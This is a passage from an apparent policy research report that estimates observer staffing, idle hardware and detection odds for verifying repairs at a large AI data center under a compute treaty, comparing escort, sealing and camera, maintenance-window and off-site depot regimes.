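| 50 | 14 | 21 | 41 |
| 140 | 39 | 58 | 116 |

Sending two observers to each event would double every staffing estimate. A new site could need about 100 observers for a while if it had the 250 failures a day implied by the early BlueLM rate.

Even for an average day, a staff of 21 is a minimum, because they would be busy for every productive hour and nobody would be free when several servers failed at once. The verifier would need 27 people to keep four observers available around the clock. If faults came at random and repair times varied as queueing models usually assume, a technician would then wait just under an hour on average for an observer. With five observers available, which takes 33 people, the average wait would fall to about 13 minutes.

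Most operators could tolerate an hour's delay. *Hyrax* (Lyu, You and colleagues, 2023) reports that half of server repairs in Microsoft's Azure cloud take three days or more, that the slowest 1% take at least 190 days, and that 2% of servers are waiting for repair at any time. At Google, testing takes hours and the wait for a technician is even longer, according to Wen and colleagues. The verifier could therefore schedule repairs by appointment and manage with fewer than 27, except when a manufacturer's engineer is on site and charging for the time.

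### Against the IAEA's inspectors

The IAEA has about 275 inspectors whom it regularly sends to verify nuclear material, according to *Safeguards* (2022), an issue of the agency's bulletin. That many people could cover 13 sites of this size at 21 observers a site, but fewer than five at the high event count.

The bulletin also has figures for checking the assumptions about working time. Inspectors typically spend half an hour clearing security and then work for four to six hours inside the plant. At four hours a day instead of the assumed six, the AI site would need 31 observers. In 2021 about 280 inspectors spent just over 14,600 days in the field, or 52 days each. If the AI site's observers worked six hours a day but only 52 days a year on site, the verifier would have to employ 88 of them. A resident team should manage many more days because it would not travel between countries, but the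 assumed 220 days leaves little time for training or writing reports.

Repairs at this one site would take about 4,560 observer shifts a year, nearly a third of the IAEA's field days worldwide. They would also use about 18,000 seals, if each repair breaks one seal that must be replaced, compared with the roughly 27,900 seals the IAEA verified in 2021.

For the operator of a large site, 21 extra people is a modest number. *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs*, published by the Australian Computer Society (ACS), cites an analysis in which AI data centers typically employ 15 to 300 people. Meta expects 1,000 permanent jobs at its Hyperion site in Louisiana. A site with 50 service events a day would need at least as many technician-hours as observer-hours, so it could not run with 15 staff even without verification.

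### What could still slip through

An illicit change made during a repair has to get past the observer, the seal and camera records, and a later check of the part. If each has an independent 30% chance of missing it, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

That figure assumes a later check on every repair. If the verifier checks only one repair in 21, as in the earlier sampling example, and each check has a 70% chance of catching a bad part, the third layer catches about 3% of changes and the combined miss rate rises to 8.7%. This triples the chance of success for an operator that needs to load altered firmware only once. It makes little difference for an operator that must divert hundreds of boards, because the sample will probably catch at least one.

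The assumption that the layers are independent is the weaker one. If the same crew watches the repair, fits the seal, points the camera and makes the later check, the three layers amount to one, and the gap can be as high as 30%. If the operator has bribed that crew, even 30% is too low for the changes the operator plans, because the crew will overlook all of them.

A small overlap between the layers' failures can double the combined miss rate. Suppose that one in ten of the observer's misses has a cause that also defeats the other two layers, such as a wrong part number on a repair ticket that everybody copies. Shared causes then contribute 3% and coincidence another 2.4%, for a total of 5.4%, compared with 2.7% if the layers failed independently. Halving the share of misses with a common cause would help the verifier more than cutting any single layer's miss rate from 30% to 25%.

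That favours spending on separating duties before adding more observers. The people who review recordings should not be the ones who stood in the hall, and neither group should hold the reference photographs alone. If two governments each supplied some of the staff, an operator would have to corrupt people with different employers and different loyalties. Separation makes absences harder to cover, because staff who do one job cannot fill in for colleagues who do another.

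### Leaving broken parts in place

The simplest way to cut the observers' work is to stop repairing some faults. Lyu and colleagues built software that switches off a faulty memory module, solid-state drive or fan and returns the server to service with slightly less capacity. It disables at most two parts of one type before the server goes to a technician.

Microsoft had used the software on some of its clusters for a few months when Lyu and colleagues published. Their larger claims come from simulations of 66 clusters over six years, in which the software cut repairs by 50–60% and technicians replaced 75% fewer memory modules, 50% fewer drives and 40% fewer fans.

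Those clusters run ordinary cloud servers, where many customers rent a small slice of a machine and don't notice that it has lost a memory module, whereas a training run uses the whole server. Still, if the same reductions applied to the memory, drive and cooling faults in the central estimate, about 8 of the 35 daily faults would need no visit and the verifier would need 17 observers. Better diagnosis would help about as much. The central estimate assumes 1.5 openings per fault, and if technicians always fixed the right part the first time, the verifier would need about 15 observers.

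Leaving a failed accelerator in place costs more, and how much more depends on whether other accelerators stop with it. At eight failures a day, 2,920 accelerators would fail in a year, so 2.9% of the site would be out of service by the end of the year if only those were lost. If each failure also disabled the other seven accelerators in its server, the figure would be about 21%.

Huawei's ReviveMoE, described by Li and colleagues, lets systems that serve trained models to users recover from an accelerator failure, even if that accelerator never returns. It moves the work to other chips and resumes in 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 seconds for a full restart. If the failed chip held the only copy of some of the model's "experts", the specialised sub-networks that divide the work, the system can reload them on another chip or continue without them. DeepSeek V3's accuracy barely changed when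 it lost one thirty-second of its experts. A site that mainly serves models could therefore go longer between repairs than one that mainly trains them.

Chip designers could reduce replacements further. *Oobleck* (2025) models accelerators that slow down somewhat with each fault and stop working only after the third. In the model, a data center would replace fewer than one of these chips on average at fault rates that would require replacing more than 50 conventional chips. Operators could benefit only after manufacturers redesigned their chips.

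In its Natick project, Microsoft also tried sealing servers up completely, in a capsule that it sank in the sea for two years. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reports that less than 1% of the servers failed, about one eighth of the rate for comparable servers on land. Microsoft credited the nitrogen in the capsule and the absence of people, who bump machines and pull out cables. Some service events at a staffed site presumably result from earlier ones, so opening machines less often might also make them fail less often. But the capsule was not a hall of modern accelerators, and the same paper predicts that performance would get steadily worse over deployments of two years or more, because failed servers stay off until the operator raises the capsule.

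Spare capacity makes any delay less disruptive, and operators may want 5–20% spare anyway. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), which presents a simulator for AI clusters, describes "warm standbys", extra servers that a training job holds from the start. A job that needs 4,096 servers might take 16 more. If a server fails, one of the 16 replaces it without the scheduler having to choose machines again. If the verifier has checked and sealed the standbys in advance, the replacement happens entirely in software and nobody opens any equipment that day.

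### Repairing in scheduled windows

Someone still has to repair the failed server eventually. The operator could do all repairs in one period each week and keep the hall locked and sealed in between.

The number of idle accelerators is the number of failures a day, times the average wait in days, times the number of accelerators that each failure stops. With weekly windows, the wait ranges from almost nothing to seven days and averages 3.5. At 17 accelerator failures a day, about 60 are waiting at any time. If each takes out a server with 8 accelerators, 476 stand idle, or about 0.5% of the site. If each takes out a rack of 72, up to about 4% of the site is idle, slightly less than the product of the three numbers because some racks will have two failures.

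| Interval between windows | Average wait | Idle if 8 accelerators stop | Idle if 72 accelerators stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.5 days | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| One week | 3.5 days | 0.5% | 4% |
| One month | 15 days | 2% | 16% |

For servers with 8 accelerators, a weekly window looks workable, since Azure already has four times as large a share of its servers waiting for repair. The average 3.5-day wait for a window would probably add to the usual delay, though, because parts and engineers have to arrive before the window opens. Pattabiraman and colleagues use three days as an example of how long a manual repair takes, but they describe their values as illustrative.

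For racks, 4% is the average, but the site has to cope with the peak of about 8% down just before a window, which would use most of a 10% reserve like IBM's. Adding the high estimate's 32 daily faults in memory, network cards and similar parts would raise average idle hardware to 1.4% with 8-accelerator servers and about 11% with racks. These rack figures are upper limits, since not every fault stops the whole rack. For instance, to replace a GB200 cache drive, NVIDIA has the technician power down only the compute tray that holds it.

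With a two-day window, a week's 350 service events still take 525 observer-hours, or about 88 shifts. The verifier would need 44 observers in the hall each day, and the operator would need as many technicians. The same 44 observers could cover a second site later in the week, again averaging about 22 per site. The savings come from not keeping anyone on standby at night and from opening a server only once when it has two faults. An observer might also cover two neighbouring repairs at once, but would then see only part of each.

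At the earlier assumed price of $30,000 per accelerator, spread over five years, hardware left idle by the weekly window costs about $3 million a year with 8-accelerator servers and about $26 million with racks. Twenty-one observers at an assumed $200,000 a year each cost about $4 million. An operator of rack-sized systems would do better to pay for several more observers than to wait a week for them. A daily window, with all repairs on the day shift, would keep the share of racks idle to about 0.6%.

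The main benefit of a maintenance window is security. Between windows, nobody has a routine reason to be in the hall, so any broken seal or movement on camera deserves an explanation. Under continuous servicing, a technician at an open rack at three in the morning looks normal. However, an operator that wanted access between windows could cause a leak deliberately and enter under the emergency exception.

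### Swapping sealed modules, and robots

The site could also avoid opening machines in the hall by extending the earlier workshop idea to a depot elsewhere. Technicians would swap whole servers or trays with their seals intact, and the depot would repair them.

An observer might need half an hour for such a swap, instead of 1.5 hours. The central estimate is 31 faults a day, excluding cables, so the hall would need about four observers. Someone would still have to watch the repairs at the depot, which would need about ten more observers if each could cover two benches. The total of 14 is a third fewer than would be needed to escort every repair in the hall, mostly because each depot observer would cover two benches.

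The operator would also have to own more hardware. If each failure sends a module of 8 accelerators away for a week, 17 failures a day keep about 950 accelerators in transit or on a bench, roughly 1% of the site. Shipping creates more handovers at which someone could swap or alter a module. A depot that served several sites would also attract attackers, because they could use one compromised repair bench to send altered modules to all of them.

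Data centers in orbit have to be serviced without technicians on site. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) assumes that dedicated machines and supervised robots will do the standard module work, and it models about 70 module replacements a year per megawatt. At that rate, a site of 100,000 H100s, which draws roughly 100 megawatts, would need about 19 replacements a day, compared with 31 in the central estimate. Both figures come partly from assumed failure rates, and the orbital one includes parts such as radiators, so their rough agreement shows only that the central estimate is of a sensible size. The paper also lists what engineers still have to develop, including standard connectors that survive many cycles and robots that can rescue other robots.

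Meta is testing robots for simpler jobs. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* describes two-armed machines that have handled cables under human supervision for about a year, and a wheeled arm in Ohio that reseats components. Infobae's *Meta estaría probando robots para reparar servidores y conectar cables* (2026) adds that Meta is trying four-wheeled ABB robots at its Prometheus campus to put components in place. Another device presses the power buttons of small computers.

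Press accounts of these trials say that robots could do 80% of the work, a figure that seems to come from one unnamed employee. Infobae reports it as up to 80% of some people's workload, while TechRadar reports the employee's worry that robots could replace 80% of technicians. Employees also complain that the robots spend too long charging.

Factory trials give better numbers, though for assembly, not repair. The Russian site ServerNews reported on robots that NVIDIA and Foxconn trained to assemble test trays for the GB300, the successor to the GB200. The robots fitted a power bar correctly more than 95% of the time and took 160 seconds, against targets of 99.5% and 124 seconds. They plugged in connectors with 90–95% success and took 40 seconds per cable, against a target of 72 seconds for all four. If the success rate applies to each connector separately, a robot would get all four right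 on the first try in 66–81% of trays. NVIDIA said the technology was not ready for mass use.

If robots do become reliable, they would help a verifier even without saving time. A robot's commands and camera images form a complete record of what it did, which no observer can produce for a human technician. If only robots worked in a hall, the operator would also have to explain every human entry. But the operator owns the robot and its software, so the verifier would have to approve the robot's programs, check that it runs only those and control the log. A robot that carries cameras would raise the operator's usual worry about spies. The robots would need repair too, probably by people.

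### Four regimes compared

The table compares four ways to run the site. The staffing estimates assume 50 service events a day, and the idle hardware estimates assume 17 accelerator failures a day. The last column assumes that misses in one layer are independent of misses in the others. Its lower figure applies if the later check covers every repair, and its higher figure applies if the check covers one in 21.

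| Regime | Verifier's staff | Extra idle hardware | Chance of missing one illicit change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escort everything | 21 to 27 | Almost none | 3% to 9% |
| Seal, film and sample | About 5 | None | 29% |
| Weekly windows, all escorted | About 21 | 0.5% (servers) to 4% (racks) | 3% to 9% |
| Sealed modules repaired off site | About 14, most of them at the depot | About 1%, as modules in transit | 3% |

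The second row is for an option with no observer in the hall, where staff spend 15 minutes on each recording and seal log and three hours on a full check of one repair in 21. This option takes by far the least staff time and is still good at catching large-scale diversion. Even if the operator could fool the cameras every time, the random checks would have an 87% chance of catching at least one of 61 altered parts. To catch a single change, though, this option depends almost entirely on the cameras.

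Sealed modules have the lowest miss rate in the table because a depot has time to check every module before resealing it. The hall and depot crews are also different people, so they are more plausibly independent than the crews in the other regimes. This advantage disappears if the depot belongs to the operator or to a manufacturer that the operator's government controls.

Seals, film and sampling would probably be enough to verify an agreement that only caps the number of accelerators, and would take about five staff per site. If the agreement restricts what the accelerators compute, the verifier needs people at the machine or a trustworthy depot.

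The verifier could also combine these regimes. Cameras could cover repairs that leave the compute tray shut, such as replacing power supplies, front drives and cables. These make up about 11 of the 35 daily faults, and escorting only the rest would take 15 observers. The verifier could add five second observers, ideally from another government, for the dozen or so times a day that technicians open a tray to replace an accelerator.
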